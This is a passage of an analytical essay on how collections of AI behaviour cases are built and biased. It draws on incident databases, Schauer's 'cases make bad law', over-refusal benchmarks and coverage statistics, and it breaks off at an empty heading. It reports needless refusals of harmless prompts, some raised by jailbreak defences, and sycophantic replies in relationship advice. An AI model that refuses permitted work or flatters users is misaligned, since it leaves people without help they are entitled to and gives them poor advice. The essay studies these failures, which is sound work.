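Incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI, are an obvious source of cases, though an incident becomes a case only once someone has ruled on how the system should have responded. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers who submit press reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the database as neither complete nor representative. Journalists favour surprising or controversial events, volunteers submit a very small fraction of what journalists publish, and nearly all the reports are in English.

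The number of articles attached to an incident doesn't indicate its importance either, because often one prolific volunteer submits most of them. One such volunteer told the researchers about searching until new articles stopped adding anything interesting or time ran out.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 46.9% of incidents in AIAAIC, another public repository, were in the United States, 6.5% in the United Kingdom and 5.9% in China. It also reports that Tesla and Facebook each deployed the system involved in about 6% of incidents in the AI Incident Database, and Google in 4%. As with the injury claims in New York, we can't tell from these counts whether harm is more common in one place or only reported more often there. To separate the two, we would need a count of harms that doesn't depend on the press, and none seems to exist. *Whose Risks Count?*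 (2026), which uses 1,901 incidents, says that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking organisations, but it states this as a limitation and doesn't estimate the size of the bias.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that collections are most likely to record harm that is sudden, dramatic and new, with an articulate English-speaking victim who has money. It contrasts this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. None of those people can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone naming the problem. The paper reasons about how such cases are filtered out but doesn't measure how many such lenders there are.

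*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children from three repositories, and every one came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or other third party. Slow harms, such as a growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone would report. The researchers didn't record countries, so they can't say which countries' children are missing from the data. The ChatGPT studies can't provide a comparison with children's ordinary use because they exclude minors.

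The selection also changes over time. Public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, while familiarity makes each one less newsworthy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that growing under-reporting is now the much larger effect. If so, a collection built from the database will have relatively few of the failures people are used to.

Incident databases record failures and contain almost no information about similar uses that went well, which is their most important omission. A curator could read every entry about chatbots and medicines without learning how often somebody asks about a dose of ibuprofen and gets a sensible answer.

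### Questions written to divide people

Laboratories can write whatever cases they like. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) built OpenAI's CoVal data set with synthetic prompts based on twelve Model Spec principles that they thought could be considered subjective, including fairness, empathy and the refusal of erotica or gore. After cleaning, 986 prompts remained. One is about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, and another is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants ranked the answers and rated what a good answer should do or avoid.

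The choice of principles skews the whole collection towards subjects that people dispute. OpenAI intended this, so it would be unfair to criticise the data set for not resembling typical ChatGPT use.

It is harder to tell which users are under-represented. The participants came from many countries, and 297 new participants from 31 countries later helped check the results. But they all judged requests from a hypothetical user, who has no country or occupation unless the prompt mentions one. There appears to be no published count of the prompts by language, place or profession. As for the verdicts, Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version of CoVal, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt, often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

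OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company changed the Model Spec in response to points on which the public and the document differed. Earlier that year, OpenAI had said it would keep adding examples from real use to its internal test set, especially ones that its models and the Model Spec did not yet fully address. Although these examples come from users, requests that the models already handle well are unlikely to be among them.

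### Why a curator might want the close cases

Case collections have good reason to favour close cases. A model would usually answer a routine request correctly without a verdict on it, while close cases show where the answer changes. Suppose parents ask an assistant whether a child can stay at home alone for an evening, and the right answer changes from no to yes at some age between 0 and 16, with every age equally likely. A curator can narrow the turning point to a single year with four verdicts by asking about a child of 8, then 12 if the answer is no, and continuing to halve the range. Four ages picked at random would leave a range of more than five years on average.

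Close cases can also reveal a tendency in a model that easy cases hide. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a language model write 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict and each side is defensible. In one, someone has won a six-month residency to document street vendors, but looks after three elderly neighbours and helps a sister with newborn twins. A model with no information about the user's values recommended staying at home. The user's values favoured achievement and independence, and every version with information about them recommended the residency. An easier dilemma would probably have produced the same advice from every version, leaving the default unnoticed.

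This defence needs reliable verdicts, but judges are most likely to disagree on close cases. If the panel wrongly says yes to the 8-year-old when the right age is 11, the curator will use the remaining three questions on younger children and arrive at a precise but wrong age. Collecting several judgments on each case would help, but the collection would then have fewer cases.

It also assumes that models handle routine requests well, which needs to be tested. Relationship advice is an ordinary request, yet Anthropic found sycophantic replies in 25% of those conversations, compared with 9% of personal guidance conversations overall. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. The rate was higher for spirituality, at 38%, but Anthropic focused on relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations in total. It wrote synthetic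 training scenarios based on the ways users push back, and the next model, Opus 4.7, was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. Other parts of the training also changed, so the scenarios may not explain the whole improvement. But Anthropic found the problem by examining common requests, and a search for famous dilemmas would probably have missed it.

How famous a topic is doesn't reliably show whether a case is close, as with the tobacco request. Another CoVal prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants wanted the model to warn the manager about the legal risks and avoid helping, even with guidance that stayed within the law. The researchers who kept the 1,000 most divisive forum posts had a better way to find close cases, because they measured disagreement among commenters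 instead of guessing it from the topic.

### What a model learns without easy cases

Suppose a collection on violence and poisons contains only requests that should make an assistant hesitate. The rule "always hesitate" fits every verdict in it. If a programmer asks "How do I kill a Python process?", meaning how to stop a running program, the nearest precedent is about killing a person, and the collection has no example showing that a request like this needs no special care.

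The question about Python comes from *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large comparison of how often models refuse. One of its tests was XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe. Meta's small model Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of them, and Alibaba's similar Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44%. Several models refused far more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench, another test of needless refusals, which suggests that alarming words can trigger a refusal even when the meaning is plain. The results varied by test but hardly changed with which of two models judged the answers, so a model that scores well on one set of harmless prompts may not score well on another.

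Safeguards can make needless refusals more common without affecting ordinary tasks, so a developer who tests only ordinary tasks can miss the increase. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) measured refusals of harmless requests with two jailbreak defences, Self-Reminder and RPO. On science, maths and coding problems, the average refusal rate stayed below 1% with either defence. On XSTest, it rose from about 12% with no defence to about 21% with Self-Reminder and 28% with RPO.

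These defences don't learn from case collections, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how many needless refusals a one-sided collection would cause. Jin and colleagues saw helpfulness fall after training on hazardous requests, which is more relevant, but they didn't compare different selections of requests. The jailbreak experiment does show that routine cases vary greatly in how much they reveal. A thousand maths problems gave no information about the programmer's question, and a random sample of ChatGPT use would mostly contain tutoring, edited emails and recipes. To learn where caution should stop, a curator has to over-represent harmless requests that look dangerous. Most of these have obvious answers, so a search for close cases would miss them too.

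Models have improved on the older tests of needless refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts, including 5,914 harmless ones from such tests, and found that the classic tests left little room for improvement. Developers may have trained their models on similar prompts, in which case adding easy lookalikes to a collection probably works, at least for requests that resemble them. Models may still needlessly refuse more specialised requests, since a biologist's ordinary questions about a pathogen can sound much worse than a programmer's about Python.

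A test made up entirely of harmless lookalikes would have the opposite fault, because a model could get a perfect score by answering everything. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on 141 biology research prompts, therefore has a separate set of 15 requests for help making something harmful. A well-aligned model should refuse these at least 95% of the time.

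## What does a vivid case do to the rule drawn from it?

A man asks an AI assistant how to get into his ex-girlfriend's email. The assistant helps him, and he uses what he finds to track her down. When the developer hears about it, they rightly decide that the assistant should have refused, and they write a rule that it must never help anyone get into another person's account. The developer wasn't thinking of a widow who needs her late husband's electricity bills or a father locked out of his six-year-old's tablet, but the rule stops the assistant from helping them too.

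In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), Schauer argues that cases routinely distort the rules judges draw from them. When judges explain how they settled a dispute, they make law for later ones. Many lawyers think that a real dispute improves the law, because the judge can see what a rule would do to actual people. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes counted it as a merit of the common law that it decides the case first and works out the principle afterwards. Holmes also warned that great cases and hard cases make bad law, but he thought of them as exceptions. Schauer suspects that ordinary cases make bad law too, simply because they are the ones in front of the judge.

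### From one case to many

Schauer starts from the fact that rules are general. Whoever makes a rule decides a whole class of cases, most of which haven't happened yet, and so does someone who only gives a reason. If the developer says that the assistant should have refused "because the account wasn't his", colleagues will apply that reason to other accounts. As evidence that courts' reasons matter later, Schauer looked at the 222 briefs that lawyers filed in the US Supreme Court in the last three months of 2004. Every one quoted an earlier decision of the Court.

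To choose a good rule, a rulemaker has to estimate what later cases will be like. Schauer's central claim is that the case at hand dominates this estimate. That does no harm if the case is typical, but an atypical case will lead to a rule that doesn't suit the cases that follow.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask the assistant about someone else's account, that 50 of them mean harm, and that the assistant can't tell which. Suppose also that refusing a well-meaning user does 1 unit of harm and helping a malicious one does 10. Refusing everyone does 950 units of harm and helping everyone does 500, so helping is the better rule. But a developer who has the stalker in mind may believe that half of the 1,000 mean harm. If that were true, refusing everyone would do 500 units of harm and helping everyone would do 5,000, so the developer chooses to refuse.

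With these harms, refusal becomes the better rule when more than 1 user in 11 (about 9%) is dishonest. The overestimate leads to the wrong rule only because the true share is below that threshold and the estimate is above it. If the true share were 20%, a developer who believed it was 50% would still choose the right rule. If helping a dishonest user did 100 units of harm, refusal would be right even at 5%. In *The Trouble with Cases*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010) extend the argument beyond the courts. They accept that it can be sensible to regulate the average case too strictly to prevent a rare disaster, but they criticize rule-makers who mistake the rare event for a typical one.

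### Why the case at hand seems typical

Schauer draws on three findings from the psychology of judgment. *Availability* is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. People buying insurance will expect more hurricanes over the next ten years if there was one last week. In the email example, availability would raise the developer's estimate of the share of dishonest users above 5%.

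*Anchoring* is the tendency to start from the first value one sees and adjust too little. Carpet and car dealers know this, so they try to name the first price. A developer who realises that the stalker was unusual may begin by assuming that most such users are dishonest, then lower the estimate to 30% and think that generous. Schauer cites an experiment in which the effect persisted even when researchers told people to ignore the starting value. However, Sherwin notes in *Judges as Rulemakers*, a reply to Schauer's article, that anchoring mainly affects numerical estimates, and judges seldom put a number on the cases they expect.

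*Issue framing* concerns which considerations people think about. When a speaker stresses some aspects of a question, listeners tend to base their opinion on those aspects, and Schauer suggests that a case can have the same effect. The stalker's request draws attention to who owns the account, but not to whether the owner has died, is a small child, or is sitting next to the user and wants help. Accurate percentages would not fix this, because the developer would still be sorting requests by the wrong feature.

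Schauer acknowledges that a case also carries real information. But he points out that last week's hurricane and a neighbour's unreliable Volvo are informative too, and people still give them so much weight that they judge badly. He concludes that the distortion probably outweighs the benefit. This seems too quick, because someone who overreacts to an example may still do better than someone who has no example. A developer who had never heard of a stalker using an assistant might assume that no users are dishonest and help everyone. If each dishonest user did 100 units of harm, that mistake would cause 5,000 units of harm, whereas refusing everyone out of exaggerated fear would cause 950.

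### The pressure to decide

Schauer thinks that having to resolve the case makes matters worse for a judge. He takes the idea from Jerome Frank and Karl Llewellyn, two legal scholars of the 1930s who held that judges find it very hard to ignore what seems fair to the people in front of them. Frank saw nothing wrong with that, but Schauer points out that a judge who is also making law will be tempted by whichever rule gives the right result in the current case, even if it gives wrong results in later ones. Having a task to complete also narrows people's attention, as when pilots busy with the controls fail to notice another aircraft.

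Judges can avoid drawing a bad rule from a vivid case by deciding the case wrongly for the sake of a good rule, or by deciding it rightly and making the rule very narrow. Schauer believes courts more often announce the rule that leads most directly to the result they want.

An experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon gives this some support. Rachlinski describes it in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, another reply to Schauer. Participants were asked whether a man was liable for an allegedly defamatory message on an internet bulletin board, which depended partly on whether such a board is like a newspaper. Some read that the man had a good character and others that he had a bad one. His character affected both whether they found him liable and whether they thought the internet resembled a newspaper, a general question that had nothing to do with him.

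Rachlinski reports two more experiments. In one, people set compensation for a pilot who had survived a crash but died on the way to safety. They awarded more if he had almost reached a town than if he had died soon after setting out. No legislature would write a scale of damages like that. In the other, Cass Sunstein and colleagues asked people to set punitive damages in a case of fraud and a case of reckless physical injury. People who saw only the fraud awarded more than people who saw only the injury, but those who saw both cases gave the larger award for the injury. The fraud was shocking compared with other frauds, while the injury was fairly ordinary for its kind, and people who saw only one case had no reason to compare the two kinds of harm.

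These experiments show that the details of a single case can sway a judgment, and in one experiment the judgment was a general one. None of them tested Schauer's claim directly by comparing rules written with a case in front of the writer to rules written without one. Schauer also suspects that a real case distorts a rule more than an imagined case does, but he offers this only as a "testable hypothesis". This hypothesis matters for AI because curators invent many of their cases. If he is right, an invented request for an ex-girlfriend's password would do less damage to the developer's rule than the real one did.

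### A newspaper advertisement and a bald tyre

Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 Supreme Court case. Civil rights leaders had bought an advertisement in the newspaper criticising how the authorities in Montgomery, Alabama, treated demonstrators, and it contained some trivial errors. The city commissioner in charge of the police sued for libel, and a jury awarded him $500,000, although he had probably suffered little or no damage to his reputation. The Court ruled for the newspaper and held that a public official who sues for libel must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or acted recklessly about its truth.

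This rule covers every public official, including a local treasurer whom a newspaper carelessly and wrongly accuses of stealing. Schauer and Zeckhauser consider that a far more typical libel case, and they think the Court would almost certainly have written a different rule if it had faced one. Schauer adds that no other country adopted the American rule in the next forty years. He doesn't claim the rule is bad, and allows that it may have been a lucky distortion.

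The comparison with other countries is weaker evidence than it looks, because Schauer himself has described American free-speech law in general as an outlier. A court in that tradition might have given newspapers unusually strong protection even if the plaintiff had been the treasurer.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court had to decide what kinds of expert testimony a trial judge should admit. The expert testifying against the tyre manufacturer was prepared to say that the tyre failed because of a defect in its design or manufacture, although it was bald and had been poorly repaired several times. Schauer argues that the Court wrote a rule for bogus experts without any serious data on how many experts are bogus. Someone could have counted them, but the missing count doesn't show that the rule was wrong, because bogus experts might have turned out to be common.

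Schauer warns that his examples may be unrepresentative and that he is as prone to these biases as any judge. He offers the examples as proof that the distortion can happen, but he also calls it frequent, which a handful of chosen cases can't establish.

Schauer took his leading examples from the Supreme Court because he expected a court that picks its own cases to be less misled by a vivid case than other courts. Rachlinski thinks the Court is especially vulnerable. A state court's mistake may stand out against other states' rulings, but no court sits above the Supreme Court and no equal court tries a different answer. If Rachlinski is right, Schauer's examples tell us less about ordinary courts than Schauer supposed. A developer that writes one set of rules for all its models is in a similar position, unless it studies how its rivals handle the same requests.

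### Do other cases put it right?

Sherwin accepts that a live dispute is more likely to distort a rule than to improve it. But she thinks two old habits partly protect judges. They look for precedents before they decide, and if no precedent applies, they look for analogies. A judge who is tempted to change a rule because it gives a bad result today will usually find at least one earlier case in which it gave a good result.

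Sherwin illustrates the search for analogies with a dispute over a cave. One person owned the land above it and another owned the entrance. Earlier decisions had given minerals to the owner of the land above, so the court gave the cave to that owner by analogy. Sherwin doesn't think caves resemble minerals in any way that settles the matter. If anything supports the decision, it is that a single rule for everything underground is simple to apply. The search is useful because reading the mineral cases gives the judge more situations to think about, which tends to keep the new rule narrow.

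She says she has no data, and the protection could fail in at least two ways. Schauer notes that people may interpret later cases in light of the first. The earlier cases may also be unusual. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine a tobacco company that settles two dozen claims, accepts defeat in a dozen more, and appeals only against a smoker who had ignored especially obvious warnings and kept smoking after falling ill. A judge who looked up ten appeals of that kind would still know little about the typical smoker. A developer who checks the rule on email accounts against a file of other stalkers has the same problem.

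The traditional reply is that the common law corrects itself as new cases come in. Schauer doubts this, partly because a good rule can look bad to anyone who sees only its failures. Suppose the assistant applies a rule to 100,000 requests and gets 99% of them right. One in ten of the 1,000 users it treats wrongly complains, and so does one in a thousand of the others. The developer then has 199 complaints, of which 100 are justified, and may conclude that the rule fails half the time. Now suppose a new rule would fix all 1,000 errors but get 2% of the other requests wrong. Tested on the complaints, it would look much better because it resolves every justified one. In use, it would nearly double the errors, to 1,980. Developers run this risk if they mainly collect requests that their models handle badly, as OpenAI has said it does for part of its internal test set.

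Schauer's other reason is that some bad rules never come up for review. A clear precedent, even a mistaken one, leaves one side with little hope of winning. As Priest and Klein's model predicts, the parties then usually settle, and the court never sees the case that would have revealed the mistake. Litigants still dispute how far the rule extends, and an insurer that expects hundreds of similar claims may think it worth challenging the rule itself. But the case that reaches the court may be unusual too, and the judge may make a new mistake while correcting the old one.

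The two worries are that rules change too often and that they change too seldom, and Schauer doesn't say which problem is more common. For an AI assistant, it probably depends on the type of error. The widow the assistant refuses will ring the electricity company and forget about the refusal, so the developer learns nothing. The woman whose ex-boyfriend found her may go to the police and the newspapers. We might therefore expect developers to keep tightening rules that are too permissive and to leave many overcautious ones alone, unless they look for needless refusals.

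A simulation by Schauer and Zeckhauser complicates the claim about clear precedents. They imagine that courts judge each company by a single feature, how badly the company misled investors, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the worst company to escape liability scored 0.64 and the mildest to be held liable scored 0.72, only cases that score between those values remain open. After 100 decisions, fewer than 2% of new cases fall in such a gap. Schauer and Zeckhauser then add more features, such as how far the investor relied on the company's statements, so that a precedent settles a new case only if that case is at least as strong on every feature. With two features, more than 20% of new cases are still open after 100 decisions, and with three, almost half are. With ten, the precedents settle none of 1,000 simulated cases.

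Real disputes have many features, so precedents of this kind would leave plenty of chances to revisit a mistake. Schauer's fear applies more to broadly worded rules, such as the one against helping with other people's accounts, which settles thousands of requests at once, however else they differ.

### Laws with people's names

Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that relying on particular cases causes problems no matter who makes the rule. American legislators often name laws after victims. Megan's Law, on released sex offenders, is named after a murdered child, and the Brady Law, on guns, is named after President Reagan's press secretary, who was shot during an attempt to assassinate the president. Gun control is mostly aimed at professional criminals and domestic violence, so an attack on a president is an odd case to start from. A famous victim can be typical, as the baseball player Lou Gehrig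 was of patients with the disease that now has his name. But legislators can hardly name a law after someone it would not have helped, even if most victims need something else.

A notorious case can change behaviour without any new rule. After a jury found against McDonald's over a customer's burns from hot coffee, other restaurants heard about the verdict but not about the similar claims that courts had dismissed, or the billions of hot drinks that people consume each year without injury. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that coffee became cooler across America. A chatbot developer that reads about a rival's lawsuit is in much the same position.

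The article's most detailed example is an arrest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in July 2009. A passer-by saw two men forcing a door and reported a possible burglary. One of them was Henry Louis Gates, a distinguished black professor at Harvard, and the jammed door was his own. He argued angrily with James Crowley, the white police sergeant who came to the house, and Crowley arrested him for disorderly conduct. The authorities dropped the charge, but the city set up a commission that was likely to influence its policies. Some commentators saw a plain case of racial profiling, while others saw an elitist attack on a good officer, who had taught his colleagues how to avoid profiling.

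Both men and the circumstances were unusual. A much more common encounter is one in which an officer tells some young black men to move along. Schauer and Zeckhauser compare a precedent to an object that casts a shadow. It should govern only the cases in the full shadow, which closely resemble it. A famous case seems to cast a larger shadow than it does, so people also apply it to cases in the *penumbra*, the half-lit area around the edge. Schauer and Zeckhauser admit the irony of using vivid examples to argue against vivid examples, as Schauer had in earlier work.

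They believe that courts can't avoid the problem, since courts always have a particular dispute before them, while legislators and agencies only sometimes have one in mind. But they don't take a position on which method is better overall. Rachlinski says more about what can go wrong without a live dispute. Legislators may fail to foresee what their words will cover. For example, Congress designed the alternative minimum tax for a small number of wealthy people who had avoided tax altogether, and it came to affect many middle-class families. Legislators also see a problem mostly from one side, as a proposal to change the way things are. Courts may see it from both sides, as when a customer sues a credit card company to get his money back in one case and the company sues a customer for what she owes in another.

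His best example of a legislative mistake is the American law on abandoned toxic waste. In the late 1970s, chemicals began to leak into gardens and basements at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built over an old industrial dump. Congress responded with a law that can make polluters and landowners pay for a clean-up even if they took reasonable care. This suited Love Canal, where families lived on top of the waste and the single company that had dumped it could still pay. At many other sites, some of the polluters had gone bankrupt, and the rest had to pay the bankrupt polluters' share. The law also set clean-up standards that make sense under a house but are wasteful on empty land. A 1987 report by the Environmental Protection Agency ranked hazardous waste disposal sixteenth among the country's environmental problems, while the public ranked chemical waste first.

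Rachlinski argues that availability may explain why Congress acted when it did, but that acting may well have been right, since Congress had neglected the problem. He thinks the error was fitting the law too closely to the details of one place. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, when a model follows the quirks of the data it was built on and then predicts new data badly, and they have standard checks for it that legislatures lack. Courts are less prone to overfitting because they can do little more than award damages or forbid something, and because the next case will have different quirks.

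He concludes that legislatures should handle old problems they can study calmly, such as tobacco, and that courts are better suited to sudden disasters, which is nearly the reverse of what usually happens. But this conclusion is a conjecture from laboratory psychology and a few laws, and he calls his own analysis indeterminate.

### Chatbots after the lawsuits of 2025

AI companies changed their chatbots' rules on suicide and on minors after publicised lawsuits in 2025. By Schauer's argument, a few terrible cases may have led the companies to write rules for rare situations. On another reading, the lawsuits exposed a serious and widespread problem that the companies should have dealt with earlier.

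The same percentage can seem to support either reading. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million weekly users, and 1 in 5,000 of them shows signs of suicidal intent in a given week. That is 0.02% of users, which sounds negligible, but it is also 10,000 people. A developer who checked 1,000 users at random would have an 82% chance of finding none of them. A lawsuit may then draw attention to a gap that random sampling missed.

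We still can't tell from the number of people at risk how often the chatbot fails them. If it responds well to 99% of them, 100 people a week get a bad response, but at 70%, 3,000 do. A lawsuit can show that a dangerous failure is possible, but the developer would have to grade a sample of these conversations to find out which figure is closer.

A real problem does not justify every rule that people propose for it. Suppose the developer makes the chatbot end any conversation that mentions suicide, and that for each user at risk, nine others raise the subject for some other reason. These might include a nurse, a novelist, a student writing about *Hamlet* and a mother whose son has died. Each week, the rule would cut off 90,000 of these people along with the 10,000 at risk. A life matters so much more than an interrupted essay that the rule might still be justified, just as refusal was right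 when each dishonest user could do 100 units of harm. But that holds only if ending the conversation protects the users at risk, and some of them may be worse off with a closed chat window than with a careful reply that helps them reach someone.

A rule-maker may also copy details of a lawsuit into the rule. If the case concerned a teenager who had talked to a chatbot for months, the obvious remedies would be parental controls and limits on long conversations. Neither would help a 45-year-old man who asks a single question. He is also less likely to appear in a lawsuit, because parents may search a child's phone and go to court, while someone who lives alone may leave nobody who knows about the conversation.

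The two readings are compatible. A notorious event can be a good reason to act but a poor guide to the details, as Love Canal was. To learn how far this applies to the chatbot rules, a company would need to estimate how many users are at risk, by age and length of conversation, and how well its model responds to each group. The estimates would have to include people whose cases have not led to lawsuits.

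## How much can a collection leave undecided?

The lawsuits of 2025 drew attention to conversations that chatbots had handled badly. To find gaps before a lawsuit exposes them, a curator has to estimate how much a collection leaves undecided, even though nobody can count the missing cases directly. Three fields have developed methods that help. Statisticians estimate how likely the next item is to be of a new kind. Software testers count the combinations of features that no test contains. Researchers in *case-based reasoning*, a branch of AI that solves new problems by reusing solutions to old ones, measure how far a problem is from the nearest solved one.

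### Kinds nobody has seen

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 requests at random from actual use and sorts them into kinds. Some kinds, such as edits to a cover letter, turn up dozens of times, while 180 kinds turn up exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* divides the number of kinds seen once by the number of requests. Here that is 180/1,000, so the next request has about an 18% chance of belonging to a kind not in the sample. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) calls this chance the *missing mass* and the other 82% the *sample coverage*.

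We can use the kinds seen once to estimate how likely the next request is to be of a kind never seen. Of the 1,000 requests in the sample, 180 are of a kind that appears only once. The requests were drawn in random order, so any of them could have come last, and the last one had an 18% chance of being new when it arrived. The next request has almost the same chance of being new.

The expected estimate is close to the expected missing mass. A kind that makes up a share p of use appears exactly once in n requests with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives an expected estimate of Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, while the expected missing mass is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ. For each kind, the two terms differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 if the kind is rare, and common kinds add almost nothing to either sum.

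In the lottery that drew 300 requests, a hundred rare kinds each made up 0.1% of use. The lottery missed about 74 of them, which together made up 7.4% of use. About 22 of the rare kinds would appear exactly once, and dividing 22 by the 300 requests also gives roughly 7.4%. If every other kind is common, a developer could therefore use this calculation to find the missed share without knowing how many rare kinds exist.

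*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. With n = 1,000 requests, the typical error is at most about 2.5 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 16% or 20%. The related Good-Toulmin estimate predicts how many new kinds further sampling will find. If 60 kinds appeared twice, the next 100 requests should bring about 17 new ones (180/10 − 60/100, plus much smaller terms).

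All of this assumes independent random draws. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states that condition when it uses the estimate, and *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) extends the idea to training data only by assuming that the data are a random sample. A curated collection is not a random sample. If a curator picks controversial requests at a hundred times the rate of routine ones, the formula at best estimates the chance that the curator's next pick will be new, which may be a poor guide to whether the next user's request will be new.

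Editing the collection distorts the estimate even more. Feng and colleagues started with 33 legal situations. If we treat each as its own kind, every kind appears once and the estimate is 100%, meaning that every future request would be of a new kind. If GPT-4 then writes three variations of each situation, and we count these as the same kind as the original, no kind appears once and the estimate falls to 0%, even though the collection's coverage has hardly changed. Removing duplicates has the opposite effect. If a curator keeps only one example of each kind, the estimate is always 100%. A developer should therefore apply the estimate to a raw sample of requests, before anyone has selected or cleaned them.

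Even then, the estimate depends on how the developer sorts the requests. Questions about medicines could be one kind, or hundreds if the developer separates them by drug, dose and patient. Finer sorting usually leaves more kinds with a single example. The estimate also doesn't identify the missing kinds, so an 18% missing mass could consist of requests for obscure recipes or include questions about overdoses.

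### Combinations nobody has tried

A curator can look for specific gaps by describing each case with a list of features. Suppose 12 yes-or-no features affect how an assistant should respond, such as whether the user is a minor or whether anyone is in danger. These features have 2¹², or 4,096, possible combinations. Feng and colleagues list five dimensions for their mobile game company and show three variations along one of them. Three variations along every dimension of all 33 seeds would produce 33 × 5 × 3 = 495 new cases. Even if each had a different combination of the 12 features, they would cover only about 12% of the 4,096. The 28 dimensions from all the workshops would have more than 268 million combinations, even with only two values each.

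Nobody expects a curator to judge every possible combination of features. *STELLAR* (2026), a tool for testing applications built on language models, treats full coverage of its features as infeasible and includes a method based on combinations of four features as a baseline. A less demanding and very common target is to cover every pair of features. Twelve yes-or-no features form 66 pairs, and each pair can take four combinations of values, for a total of 264. Each case contains 66 of these, so a few well-chosen cases can cover them all.

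*Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) reports that six cases can cover every pair among 10 yes-or-no features, and seven cases can do it for 15. Seven are therefore enough for our 12. In the first of the seven cases, every feature is a no. Across the other six, each feature is a yes in exactly four cases, and no two features are a yes in the same four. Any two features are therefore both a no in the first case. They are both a yes in at least one other case, because two sets of four cases out of six must overlap. And because the two sets are different, each feature is a yes in some case where the other is a no.

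A software tester would be glad to need only seven tests. If a program crashes whenever two settings occur together, one test with both settings will expose the fault. A verdict is harder to interpret because it may depend on other details of the case. Suppose the only case that combines a minor with a medical question also involves a forged prescription, and the verdict is to refuse. The assistant can't infer from that verdict what to do when a 15-year-old asks about the side effects of her own tablets. The seven cases cover every pair, but the other 4,089 combinations still have no verdict.

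Changing one feature at a time makes verdicts easier to interpret, because any change in the verdict must come from that feature. Feng and colleagues vary their seeds in this way, which software testers call *base choice*. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, proves that base choice covers 75% of the possible combinations of two features, however many yes-or-no features there are. With 12 features, it takes 13 cases and covers 198 of the 264 combinations. It misses the combinations in which both features differ from the starting case. For the game company, the variations might include one in which some players are children and one in which advertisers share their data, but none in which both are true. Coverage is 50% for combinations of three features, and lower for larger groups. Feng and colleagues start from 33 seeds,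 so the variations on one seed may cover combinations that the variations on another miss.

Kuhn and colleagues mention a study of five programs with 128 planted faults, in which base choice found as many faults as a method designed to cover every pair. They also note that testers find rapidly fewer additional faults once they go beyond pairs. We can't assume that verdicts also rarely depend on combinations of more than two facts. Whether an assistant should help a father read his daughter's messages, for example, may depend on her age, whether she is missing, and whether he has hurt her before.

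A large collection can still miss simple combinations. Kuhn and colleagues measured more than 7,000 tests for a spacecraft system that engineers had prepared carefully, but without aiming to cover pairs of variables. The tests included every combination of values for only 82% of the pairs. Some developers of safety tests for language models now measure coverage in similar ways. *ASTRAL* (2025) crosses harmful topics with features such as writing style, partly because earlier test sets had fewer prompts about political beliefs than about sexually explicit content. *RACC* (2026) counts how many pairs of safety concepts occur together in test prompts. These measures can show that a test is narrow, but someone must still decide the right answer to a prompt with a new pair of features.

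### Finding the missing combinations

A list of every missing combination would soon be too long to read. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) avoid this by searching for the most general gaps. They define a *pattern* as a description that fixes some features and leaves the rest open. "The user is a minor" is a pattern, and "the user is a minor asking about medicine in Spanish" is a more specific one. The curator sets a threshold, which is the fewest cases a pattern should have.

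The simplest version of the search starts with a pattern that leaves every feature open and so matches every case. It then fixes one feature at a time. When a pattern has fewer matching cases than the threshold, the search stops along that branch, because fixing more features can never increase the number of matches. The method reports such a pattern only if every pattern with one fewer fixed feature has enough cases. If a collection with 12 yes-or-no features has no cases about minors, the method lists minors once instead of listing all 2,048 combinations that include them.

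Asudeh and colleagues applied this to records of 6,889 people from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal offenders, using sex, age, race and marital status. With a threshold of 10, they found 65 of these general gaps, 19 of which involved only two attributes. For example, the data included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had reoffended. Someone who relied on those two records might conclude that all widowed Hispanic people reoffend.

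The list of gaps can still be long. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 features, the search found several thousand gaps at a threshold of 50. Only one involved a single feature and fewer than forty involved two, so a curator could reasonably start with these. An expert also has to remove combinations that cannot occur or don't matter.

The method can't find gaps that involve a feature nobody has listed, such as whether the man with the violent guest was safe. A collection could have verdicts for all 4,096 combinations of the listed features and still give the same answer to a man in danger and a man who is only annoyed. The method also doesn't account for how often a combination arises, so a curator who uses it may look for cases that no user will ever bring.

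### How far away is the nearest case?

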